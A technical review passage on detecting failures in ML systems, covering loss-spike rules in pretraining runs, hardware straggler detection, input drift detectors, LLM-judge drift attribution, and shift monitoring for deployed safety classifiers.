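- The restart rule required ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2. It then resumed the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model, and the software wrote one about every 250 steps.)
- The alert rule required only five consecutive steps above 0.95, at least one of them above 0.99. It sent a message and left the run alone.

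The rule doesn't cause a restart after a spike of a few steps, because all ten losses have to be high, or during a slightly raised plateau, because one of them has to be very high. If the tenth high step falls at a random point in the 30-minute cycle, the restart comes 15 minutes later on average. Going back to the checkpoint removes any damage to the model, so this delay wastes only computing time. But the rule can't warn of a spike in advance, since it reacts only once the loss has risen.

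The thresholds are absolute loss values, which is a problem if the normal loss changes. Pretraining had two phases, and a planned change in the mixture of text between them raised the average loss from 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps of the first phase to 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. With the old thresholds, an ordinary stretch of ten steps would have met the first condition of the restart rule. A rise of 0.10 in a single step would then have been enough to trigger a restart, compared with 0.32 before the change. The alert rule would have sent a message at almost every check.

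The same thresholds would have been much too loose later in training. After pretraining, the developers continued training on more carefully chosen data, and the average loss fell to 0.41. At that level, the loss would have to stay more than twice as high for ten steps before the rule triggered a restart. The developers say the thresholds need retuning whenever the loss range shifts.

### A score that follows the curve

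To count spikes afterwards, the developers used a robust z-score that they had introduced with *K2-V2*:

*z*ₜ = (*y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (1.4826 × MADₜ).

Here *y*ₜ is the current loss and *m*ₜ is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run. MADₜ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between each loss in that window and the rolling median at the same step. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations are normally distributed. A spike begins when *z* exceeds 5 and ends once *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps.

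For example, suppose nine recent losses, sorted by size, are 0.878, 0.882, 0.884, 0.887, 0.890, 0.893, 0.898, 0.899 and 0.903, with a median of 0.890. If the rolling median was also 0.890 at each of these steps, the median distance from it is 0.008, and the denominator is 0.0119. A loss of 1.07 then scores 0.18/0.0119, or about 15. The log of the largest model contains a spike of about this size, which lasted one step and did no harm.

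The score is robust because it uses medians, which a few extreme values hardly change. If the loss of 1.07 enters the window, a second spike of the same height still scores about 16. With the mean and standard deviation, it would score only 2.8 because the first spike would have inflated the standard deviation.

The score adjusts to a gradual decline in the loss, but an abrupt planned change disrupts it. With the denominator from the example, the jump from 0.88 to 1.10 scores about 18. The score would stay high until new data filled half the window, which takes about 1,000 steps. A developer who knows about the change can start a new window.

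A live monitor also couldn't calculate the score exactly as the developers did. They took the medians only from the steps that led to the final model, and nobody knows during a run which steps those will be.

### Spikes and rollbacks in six runs

When a run resumes from a checkpoint, it discards the steps after that checkpoint. The table separates spikes that remained in the final model's history from those on discarded branches. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps.

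| Model size, in billions of parameters | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Share of spikes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 3.9 |
| 32 | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 0.5 |
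| 375, first phase | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375, second phase | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 4.6 |

If the fluctuations were independent and normal, a run of 1.1 million steps would exceed a score of 5 only about 0.3 times on average. Nearly all these spikes are therefore more than ordinary noise, but most were not failures. The 3.7-billion-parameter model trained through 225 of its 226 spikes, and *K2-Horizon* counts its run among the stable ones. A rule that rolled training back whenever the score exceeded 5 would have interrupted that run more than 200 times.

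The height of a spike is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Among the spikes that remained in the history of the largest run's first phase, the median peak score was about 17, yet half lasted four steps or fewer. A harmful spike began at step 84,114. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still elevated when the branch ended 433 steps after the spike began. The run then resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same stretch without trouble.

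The count of 184 discarded spikes in the first phase overstates the number of separate failures because it includes every replay of the same steps. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five had a spike there or within the next four steps. The run got past this point only after a rollback to step 196,000. A little later, the run resumed more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to an earlier checkpoint solved the problem. The developers deliberately set no limit on such repeats, because repeated failure at one step is a sign to engineers that the checkpoint is bad.

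In *K2-V2*, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. Only the smallest *K2-Horizon* run has a similar pattern. The learning rate fell during pretraining in both of these runs but stayed at its peak in the other five. The developers suspect that keeping the rate at its peak caused the late spikes, but the runs also differ in size and data, so the comparison can't confirm this. A developer who relied on the *K2-V2* pattern and stopped monitoring the 32-billion-parameter run after 40% of training would have missed about half its spikes.

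Some problems may not show in the loss. During later training of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, its scores on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points at one checkpoint, then recovered by the next evaluation. The loss did not spike, so a monitor on it would have raised no alarm. The drops could be measurement errors, since *K2-V2* attributes some unstable mathematics scores to its grading software misreading changes in answer format.

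### How much notice the gradient norm gives

The gradient norm is the most obvious candidate for an earlier signal. *K2-Horizon* models the probability that a spike begins at a given step of the largest run from the gradient norm in the preceding steps. The analysis adjusts for the time since the last spike or restart and for the number of recent spikes, because spikes cluster and a run may behave differently just after a restart.

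Only the last ten steps before a spike showed a clear signal. When the logarithm of the gradient norm was one standard deviation higher over those steps, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second. Higher values 11 to 100 steps before a spike did not measurably raise the odds further. The developers don't count even the signal in the last ten steps as an independent warning, because it may already be part of the spike.

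Even if it were a real warning, most alarms based on it would be false. In the first phase, a kept spike began about once in 2,500 steps. A gradient norm raised by three standard deviations multiplies the odds by 1.9³, or about 7, which gives a probability of roughly 1 in 370 at the next step. Such a signal could justify a cheap automatic response, such as limiting the size of the next update, but not stopping the run. (The training software already capped large gradients, on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase.)

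This result comes from one run. It also concerns a single number for the whole network, so it doesn't rule out earlier signs inside particular layers, where Qiu and colleagues found theirs.

### Forecasting failure across many runs

Zhao and colleagues looked for warning signs in a much wider range of runs. Their main benchmark, built from 682 public training runs, tests how well a forecaster can predict the rest of a run's curve from the first 20% and the run's settings, description and code. A forecast scores 0 if it is no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 if it is perfect.

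The best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves, and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best scores were 0.43 and 0.13, respectively. All methods did worse on runs that members of the public had uploaded, largely because the logs were sparse.

The curve-fitting method that scored 0.62 on forecasting could not predict which runs would fail. In the separate test on 100 failing and 200 healthy runs, its area under the ROC curve was between 0.45 and 0.48, no better than guessing. The best language models reached 0.74 when the stretch of log they saw ended 2% of the run's planned length before the failure, and at most 0.67 when the stretch ended 10% before it.

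The researchers also simulated live monitoring, with up to four checks per run and thresholds that allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets. The other figures, apart from the last column, are shares of a run's planned length. The last column gives the failure rate above which stopping every flagged run would save more training than it wasted, if all runs were equally long.

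| Monitor | Failures caught | Median lead time | Training saved per failing run | Training lost per healthy run | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on curve statistics | 41% (32–51%) | 60% | 20% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% (27–46%) | 9% | 7% | 15% | 68% |
| Logistic regression | 35% (26–44%) | 10% | 9% | 8% | 47% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% (21–39%) | 17% | 11% | 16% | 59% |
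| Claude Opus 5 | 29% (21–38%) | 8% | 7% | 16% | 70% |
| Loss-spike rule | 17% (10–25%) | 8% | 4% | 12% | 75% |

Flagging one run in five at random would catch about 20% of the failures, so there is no sign that the loss-spike rule can forecast them. That fits the *K2-Horizon* logs, where a typical spike was harmless. For the boosted trees, the interval is 15% to 26% for training saved and 13% to 22% for training lost. With any of the monitors, stopping every flagged run would be justified only if nearly half of all runs failed.

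The researchers left out a threshold on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of a reference model. The threshold caught 51% of the failures (42–61%), but 38 of the 100 runs counted as failures because of their KL divergence.

If 5% of 1,000 runs failed, the boosted trees would give about 20 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. Across the uncertainty interval for the catch rate, that share varies only from 8% to 12%.

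The language models may raise some false alarms because a run's settings look risky. In a sample of 90 alarms, the models' explanations mentioned the settings for 77% of the false alarms and 50% of the correct early ones. Explanations for the correct early alarms more often mentioned the curve's shape and the gradient norm. Settings that look risky are probably common among runs that finish normally.

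### Slow machines

Hardware problems also cause training failures, and telemetry is often more informative about these. Large runs spread each step over hundreds or thousands of GPUs that have to wait for one another, so a single slow machine can delay the whole run without crashing it. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, such machines don't necessarily produce an error code. The operators had no record of the speed of each step, and noticed slow machines only when they compared different sessions.

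Slowdowns are common in large training jobs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GREYHOUND*, inspected 27 jobs that each used at least 512 GPUs. Sixteen had slowdowns, which lasted 72 minutes on average and delayed completion by about a third. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) found that 42.5% of jobs in another set were at least 10% slower than they should have been. Many of these delays came from uneven division of the work, not faulty hardware. A change detector cannot catch a job that is slow from its first step, because the job's speed never changes.

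### Bayesian online change-point detection

Wu and colleagues detect slowdowns by applying Bayesian online change-point detection to the time each training step takes. This method keeps a probability for every possible answer to the question of when the last change happened. Each new reading updates these probabilities in three steps:

1. For each possible start of the current stretch, calculate how probable the new reading is, given the readings since that start.
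2. Multiply each start's probability by this figure and by the chance that no new change has just occurred.
3. Add the possibility that a new stretch begins with this reading, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose step times have long had a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.2. The operator assumes that the mean changes once in 1,000 steps on average, and that any new mean between 5 and 25 seconds is equally likely. Then one step takes 11 seconds. Its probability density is 0.0000074 if the mean has not changed and 0.05 if it has. Multiplying the ratio of the second density to the first by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of about 6.7 to 1 for a change, or a probability of 87%.

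If the next step also takes 11 seconds, a lasting change is practically certain. If it takes 10 seconds, the probability of a lasting change falls below 1%, because a single slow step now explains the data better. An operator can avoid most false alarms from isolated slow steps by waiting until the probability of a lasting change is very high.

Like the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the method combines all possible starting points of a change, but it also needs a prior probability of change. If every part of the model is right, alarms raised when the probability of a change reaches 95% are false at most 5% of the time. This guarantee differs from a bound on the ARL and depends on the operator's guesses about how often changes occur and how large they are. The usual version also treats readings between changes as independent. If step times are autocorrelated, for instance because long texts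 arrive in groups, it can raise a false alarm during an ordinary run of slow steps.

The number of possible starting points grows with every reading. *Bagel* (2026) presents a faster version that merges some of the estimates, and applies it to recorded traffic from a language-model service. The algorithm estimated that changes occurred at time bins 400, 675 and 981, and raised alarms 7, 278 and 20 bins after those estimated times. The first and third changes were easier to detect because they affected the overall level as well as the daily pattern.

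### From an alarm to the faulty part

In the system that Wu and colleagues built, an alarm starts light measurements on each group of GPUs while training continues. These measurements narrow down where the problem could be. The system then pauses training briefly and tests the suspect GPUs and network links directly. This second check prevents much of the disruption that a false alarm would otherwise cause.

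In a test on 499 small jobs in a working cluster, the system agreed with human inspection on 498. With one error, it missed at most one of the 49 slow jobs and flagged at most one of the 450 healthy ones. Labelling every job healthy would have been right 90% of the time. The result applies to the whole procedure, including the direct tests, not to the change detector alone. The jobs were identical copies of two small training tasks, which makes normal behaviour easier to learn than in a large, changing run.

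Slowdowns are easier to detect in some components than in others. *Falcon* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that the time to move data varied across jobs by about 1% within a GPU and by 29% between machines. If readings within one job vary as much, a 10% slowdown is ten standard deviations inside a GPU but a third of one on the network. By CUSUM's first-order law, detecting the network slowdown with an ARL of 10,000 would take about 155 readings.

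### Comparing machines with one another

*Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that ByteDance ran for more than a year. The monitor compares each machine with the others at the same moment, so it does not need a stable history. In a well-balanced training job, all machines do similar work at the same time, so a planned change should affect them all alike. The monitor uses a small neural network to smooth short windows of measurements, such as processor use and network traffic, then calculates how far each machine's smoothed measurements are from the others'. It raises an alarm if the same machine stands out for about four minutes.

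On a dataset of 150 confirmed faults, 90% of Minder's alarms were correct, and it caught 88% of the faults. With a standard statistical distance measure, 79% of alarms were correct, and it caught 77% of the faults. Minder is weaker when a fault spreads to many machines within seconds, because no single machine stands out.

The paper's headline reaction time of 3.6 seconds is only the time that one check takes. In the example settings, checks run every eight minutes, so with the four-minute requirement an alarm would come 4 to 12 minutes after a fault, or about 8 minutes on average. That is still much faster than engineers, who took over half an hour on average to find the faulty machine. But if a job stops five minutes after a fault, only one alarm in eight would come before the stop. Most faults gave abnormal readings for more than five minutes, so the real share may be higher.

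*Holmes* (2025) reports a time of 30.3 seconds, but only for locating a problem. In simulations, it located 97% of problems correctly. *CCL-D* (2026), tested on up to 4,000 GPUs, uses a one-minute window to detect slow communication and waits five minutes before it treats a stalled job as hung, a delay that faster diagnosis cannot shorten.

The direction of a signal can also be misleading. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that collects timings from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job slows down, the GPU causing the delay is usually the one that spends the least time in shared communication, because it arrives last and doesn't have to wait for the others.

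Some operators judge the whole system by its results. *Guard* (2026) combines continuous monitoring with separate tests of suspect machines, and reports that variation in performance between runs fell from 20% to 1%. This is a large practical gain, but it doesn't show how many alarms were false or how much of the improvement came from the monitoring.

Minder's precision may also be lower in continuous use than on a dataset of confirmed faults. With a check every eight minutes, a job gets 180 checks a day, but Deng and colleagues report an average of about two faults a day. Minder would catch about 1.8 of those, so to keep 90% of its alarms correct, it could raise no more than about one false alarm per 950 checks.

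## Tests of monitors for deployed models

Deng and colleagues tested Minder on confirmed faults, so its false alarm rate in continuous use is uncertain. For monitors of deployed models, researchers can measure that rate directly by building a stream in which nothing changes and running the whole monitor on it as a null control. They can then inject a change at a known point and measure how long the monitor takes to detect it.

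### Thirty days with nothing wrong

Correct answers often arrive long after a model makes its predictions, if they arrive at all, so many teams monitor the inputs instead. A drift detector compares recent inputs with a reference sample and raises an alarm if they differ. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* tests five such detectors on census records with 14 features, such as age. On each of 30 simulated days, the detectors received a random batch drawn from the reference sample, so every alarm was false. The test was repeated five times.

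The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring. It divides a feature's range into ten bins that each hold a tenth of the reference data. If bin *i* holds a share *r*ᵢ of the reference data and *a*ᵢ of today's batch, then

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ).

The usual rule raises an alarm above 0.2, whatever the size of the batch. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

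*D* = max |*F*(*x*) today − *F*(*x*) in the reference|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of values at or below *x*. It converts *D* into a p-value that allows for the batch size.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all the features at once. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to distinguish today's records from the reference, and raises an alarm if the classifier does this too well. The table gives the average number of days out of 30 with a false alarm.

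| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

PSI raises false alarms on small batches because of sampling noise. With ten bins and no change in the data, it averages about 9/*n* for a batch of *n* records, which is 0.045 for 200 records and 0.18 for 50, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2. With 14 features and 50 records a day, at least one feature will exceed the threshold almost every day. At 100 records, the same approximation predicts alarms on at most a quarter of days, but the test produced them on nearly all days. This may be because some features had more bins or many rare values.

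The study then shifted the age feature gradually over ten days, with batches of 200. For a shift of ten years, the KS test raised an alarm on 68% of the days and took 4.2 days to raise the first one. PSI raised an alarm on 66% of the days and took 3.6 days, but it had eight times as many false alarm days as the KS test. MMD missed even a shift of 20 years, perhaps because the other 13 features diluted it.

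The study's tables do not support either part of its conclusion that applying Bonferroni's correction across the 14 features greatly reduces false alarms but makes detection less sensitive. For all three statistical tests, the false alarm counts are identical with and without the correction at every batch size, and the study reports detection results only without the correction. The stated corrected significance level of 0.007 is also wrong, since 0.05/14 is about 0.0036.

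The uncorrected counts also look too low. A 5% test on a single feature should give a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, but these tests averaged at most 0.6. MMD and LSDD compared each batch with 100 random shuffles of the data. At either corrected level, they can raise an alarm only if no shuffle gives a more extreme result, which happens by chance on about 0.3 days in 30. Over all ten batch sizes, MMD averaged 0.18 days and LSDD 0.34. The uncorrected counts may therefore actually include the correction. If so, a team using an uncorrected 5% level should expect more false alarms than the table shows.

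Each batch was an independent random sample, so the study did not test the effect of autocorrelation. In a live service, neighbouring days share users, news events and software versions, so one harmless event could cause alarms for several days in a row.

### Detectors with their false alarms removed

A comparison of detection rates means little if the detectors have different false alarm rates. *What Changed?* (2026) adjusts each detector until it raises no alarm on simulated streams without a change. DDM and EDDM, two common detectors that monitor a model's error rate, raised false alarms at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley avoided them only with a threshold so high that it missed every change in SEA, a standard benchmark in which the correct decision boundary moves. ADWIN, which compares older and newer readings in a window of varying length, missed 60% of those changes. A betting e-process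 raised no false alarms, but its delay was 20% longer.

The study used ten streams of each kind, so even with no false alarms in ten streams, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

The calibrated detectors that monitor errors also raised alarms when the mix of inputs changed but the relation between inputs and correct answers did not. An operator might wrongly conclude from such an alarm that the model had learned an outdated relation, and retrain the model for that reason.

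### A worse product or a changed judge

Finding the cause of an alarm is even harder when a language model, called the judge, grades the product's answers. The scores can fall because the product has become worse or because the judge's provider has updated the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with a fixed set of 200 answers, called anchors, that people have already scored. Because the anchors stay the same when the product changes, a shift in the judge's scores on them points to a change in the judge.

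The method runs two e-processes. The one for the product uses a cheap judge on every answer and an expensive judge on a random 30% of them. It accumulates evidence that quality has fallen by more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, for some combination of topic and type of quality, such as helpfulness in creative writing. The other is for the judge. After every five answers, the expensive judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again, and the monitor calculates

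gap = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2.

If *g*₀ is the average gap for the original judge, a bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ(*g*₀ − gap).

The bet size λ depends only on earlier gaps. For example, suppose *g*₀ is 0.5, λ is 1, and the judge scores an anchor at 0.5 when people scored it at 0.75. The gap is 0.375, and the evidence grows by a factor of 1.125. Another bet, with the sign reversed, tests for a more lenient judge. With five types of quality, two directions and an allowed error of 10%, the alarm threshold is 100.

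Choosing the anchors at random keeps these bets fair even if the product's traffic is autocorrelated. The bets also require the average gap to be exactly *g*₀ while the judge is unchanged. Li ensured this in the experiments by reusing the original judge's stored scores. In a live service, *g*₀ would have some error if the judge's scores varied from one call to the next.

The verdict depends on the two alarm times and a waiting period of *W* answers:

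- If neither e-process raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the judge alarm comes before the product alarm, up to *W* answers after it, or without one, the verdict is "judge".
- If the product alarm comes and no judge alarm follows within *W* answers or came earlier, the verdict is "system", meaning the product.

If the judge never changes, the chance of wrongly blaming it is at most 10%, however long monitoring continues. The chance of wrongly blaming the product when the judge has changed has no such bound. A stricter judge lowers the product's scores too, so the judge alarm has to come soon enough to prevent this mistake.

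Li tested the method on assistant answers and on summaries, with 60 streams of 1,200 items for each condition. The judge changed after item 300. The table compares three ways of monitoring the same anchor scores, with results for assistant answers first and summaries second.

| Monitor | False alarms without a change | New model version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test at the 5% level | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
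| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| Judge e-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |

The z-test, which Li describes as the usual industry practice, repeats a 5% test with each new anchor score without correcting for the repetition. It raised an alarm in every stream in which the judge changed, but the alarm came before the change in 16 of the 60 streams of assistant answers and 10 of the 60 streams of summaries. It also raised an alarm in most streams without a change, so its alarms are weak evidence that the judge has changed. Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms after calibration on 60 extra streams without a change, but on assistant answers it detected the new model version no more often than it raised false alarms.

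Li tested a real version change by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07. The full method returned the verdict "judge" in all 60 streams of assistant answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. The median delay was 498 items for answers and 555 for summaries, or roughly 100 and 111 anchor scores. With 50 anchors and a new anchor score only every 20 items, the method detected the change in 7% of streams.

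A more lenient judge can't cause a false verdict against the product, because the product e-process looks only for falling scores. The stricter prompt was therefore a harder test. With *W* = 50, the method wrongly blamed the product in 29 of 120 streams of assistant answers, and with *W* = 300 it did so in ten. On summaries, where the prompt changed the scores more, the errors fell from five in 120 to none. (The paper's abstract gives this last result as 240 out of 240, but its table covers 120 streams.)

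In half of these streams the product had also become worse, but "judge" still counted as the correct verdict, so an operator would have learned of only one of the two problems. When only the product became worse, the method correctly attributed the decline to the product in 41 of 60 streams of assistant answers and 56 of 60 streams of summaries. In most of the other streams it raised no alarm. The method costs about 64% as much as using the expensive judge on every answer.

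### Monitoring a safety classifier

A safety classifier scores each prompt for harmfulness, and usually nobody checks the score right away. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored the scores of four such classifiers. The monitor calculates the KS distance *D* between the latest 100 or 200 scores and the same number from the start of the stream. The test had 800 streams, each with 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other sources, most of them harmful.

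To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 control streams without a change, recorded the highest value of *D* in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values. Like the calibration by Ding and colleagues, this accounts for the correlation between overlapping windows. In 694 of the 800 cases (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching control stream. In the other 106 cases, it also raised an alarm on the changed stream, but either did so before the change or raised one on the control stream too. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

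False alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the classifiers. Noise in the thresholds could explain much of this spread. A threshold set at the 97th percentile of 50 maxima lies between the second and third highest. Even if the 50 control streams were separate, such a threshold would have a true false alarm rate above 9% about one time in ten. The streams overlapped, because they all came from a pool of 1,000 prompts, which is enough for only two separate streams of 500. One of the 50 contained the same prompts as the streams Leong used to measure false alarms, so those rates are not an independent check.

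Ordinary variety in harmless prompts caused more problems. When Leong added harmless chat, programming and creative-writing prompts, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

### What remains of the martingale guarantee

Leong also tried a monitor with many short conformal test martingales, which needs no separate threshold for each classifier. The monitor computes a p-value, p, from each new score's rank among 500 fixed reference scores, then multiplies each martingale by 0.3*p^(−0.7). It starts a new martingale with every score and keeps the latest 50. It raises an alarm when any of them reaches 50/0.05, or 1,000.

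If every bet were fair given the past, each martingale would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching that threshold, and the chance of any false alarm over the first 50 scores would be at most 5%. New martingales keep starting after that, and each raises this bound by 0.1 percentage points. The bound reaches 50% at 500 scores and 100% at 1,000, after which it no longer limits the chance of a false alarm.

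The only formal guarantee left is a 5% bound over at most 50 scores, and it depends on the bets being fair given the past. They may not be fair, because the monitor reuses one reference set, and Leong does not prove that they are.

The measured false alarm rate was much lower, at most 1% over 200 longer streams per classifier. But Leong drew those streams from the 500 reference scores, so the reference set matched them perfectly. New harmless prompts would match it less well, so the test left out the error that could make the bets unfair.

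Another of Leong's comparisons shows how much the amount of reference data matters. It tested the KS monitor and a betting test that never restarts on a change that affected 30% of prompts. With the same 500 reference scores, both caught all ten cases, and the KS monitor took 72 prompts on average, compared with 123 for the betting test. With only 100 reference scores, the KS monitor caught four of the ten, which made the betting test with 500 seem better.

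None of these streams had the autocorrelation of real conversations. For autocorrelated traffic, Leong suggests keeping only some readings from each session, but notes that this may reduce the dependence without making the readings exchangeable.

### Conversations that fail without looking worse

A change in scores is an early warning only if it comes before the failure. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) sets three conditions for this. The signal must raise an alarm earlier in a conversation than an accuracy monitor does, it must maintain its false alarm rate on unchanged conversations, and it must do both for several models.

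In the main test, three models each took part in 30 conversations of 100 turns. The user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and at every turn asked a question about the current state. A program calculated the correct answers. The models answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly, but only about 10% of those after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions never became harder.

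The signals that can be computed without the correct answers showed little of this. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the conversation. Logical coherence, which measures whether neighbouring steps of reasoning contradict each other, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. A model that has lost track of the stock can still reason coherently from the wrong number and give the same wrong answer each time.

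The early collapse also left no healthy period to use as a baseline. Şenol therefore ran a version that replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state. Accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher than with the history, and the only planned changes were in question difficulty. A CUSUM on the 20-turn average of accuracy detected these changes within 33 turns in six of 18 conversations for Llama-3 70B and one of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. These low detection rates were partly due to the design, since the monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes came at turn 34.

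Şenol later tried a CUSUM on single readings, with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. Applied to coherence, it detected five, five and eight of 18 changes for the three models. Where the coherence and accuracy monitors both raised an alarm, the coherence alarm came first in three of five conversations for GPT-4o-mini, neither of two for Llama and one of seven for Gemma. These earlier alarms were too few and too inconsistent across models to count as early warning.

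A single conversation may also be too short to reveal a moderate decline. Suppose a monitor averages the last *W* answers from each of *m* conversations, and accuracy falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁. If the answers are independent, detecting the fall with a probability of 80% and a false alarm probability of 5% requires

*p*₀ − *p*₁ ≥ (1.64 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / √(*mW*).

With *W* = 20 and *p*₀ = 0.8, the smallest detectable fall is 0.24 for a single planned check of one conversation. Allowing for 67 checks raises it to 0.38. Pooling 18 conversations lowers it to 0.05 for one check and 0.09 for 67 checks. Positive correlation between answers raises all four figures.

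Pooling six conversations detected all the planned changes for Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two pooled streams without a change, and one of Gemma's raised a false alarm. Even with no alarms in two streams, the false alarm rate could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is at most 5% would take 59 such streams with no alarms.

The models were weak by the standards of late 2026. Şenol also tried Gemma 4 31B, but even the hardest questions were too easy for it to be useful in the test. Stronger models might fail later in a conversation or in a different way.

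### Warning before a response breaks down

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* times alarms relative to the word, or part of a word, where a response starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches the length limit. The study tested the length and repetition rules described earlier, as well as probes, which are simple linear formulas applied to a model's internal activations as it writes. The researchers set each probe's threshold to raise an alarm in at most 5% of healthy responses in a validation set, then kept it fixed.

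The table gives the results for probes that leave the model unchanged. Each probe detected at least 99% of the failures. The early share includes only responses with an alarm. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Failed responses | First alarm before the onset | Same share for random alarms | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 116 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before the onset |
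| Llama 3.1 8B | 284 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 315 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The probes for Apertus and Llama gave early warning much more often than random alarms did, but the Mistral probe mostly detected failures already under way. All three had an AUROC above 0.99, so AUROC is a poor measure of lead time. Training extra weights below the probes made them flag many more tokens before the onset of failure, but hardly increased the share of responses with an early first alarm.

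False alarm rates stayed between 5.2% and 5.6% on new responses to similar kinds of prompts. But on prompts from two sources absent from training, only 20% of Llama's first alarms and 12% of Mistral's came before the repetition began. The probes may also rely partly on response length, because for Apertus and Llama the repetition usually starts after a healthy response would have ended.

The Apertus test had about 3,650 responses, so a false alarm rate of 5.6% means roughly 200 false alarms, compared with 116 correct ones. About 76 of the correct alarms came before the onset, so only about one alarm in four was a true early warning. That proportion could be acceptable if the system responds to an alarm by generating the answer again, but not if it pages an engineer.

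### Agents and robots

An agent's task or a robot's movement has a clear beginning and end, so an operator can collect complete successful attempts and calibrate a monitor on them. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents. Another model scores each step, and the monitor estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed attempt than in a successful one. The threshold is based on the highest estimate from each successful calibration attempt. Steps within an attempt can therefore depend on one another, but the attempts must be independent and come from the same distribution as later ones.

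On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful attempts. Their monitor raised false alarms in 31% and caught 78% of failures. The step scores without calibration caught 84% of failures but raised false alarms in 60% of successful attempts. A variant of Ville's threshold had a false alarm rate of 41%, slightly above the limit, because the monitor only estimates the likelihood ratios, so the bets are no longer exactly fair. The calibration needs at least 59 successful attempts to keep the false alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

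Calibration on past attempts stops being reliable when conditions change. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, built a monitor for robots that keeps adjusting. It calculates a risk score during each attempt and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold τ. After each successful attempt, the threshold changes by

0.05 × (alarm − 0.1),

where "alarm" is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise. This is the rule behind adaptive conformal intervals, with a target of 10%. That rule can hide a lasting fault by adjusting to it. Updating only after successes reduces the danger, because correct alarms on failed attempts don't raise the threshold. When the researchers updated it after every attempt instead, the monitor caught 29% of failures rather than 94%.

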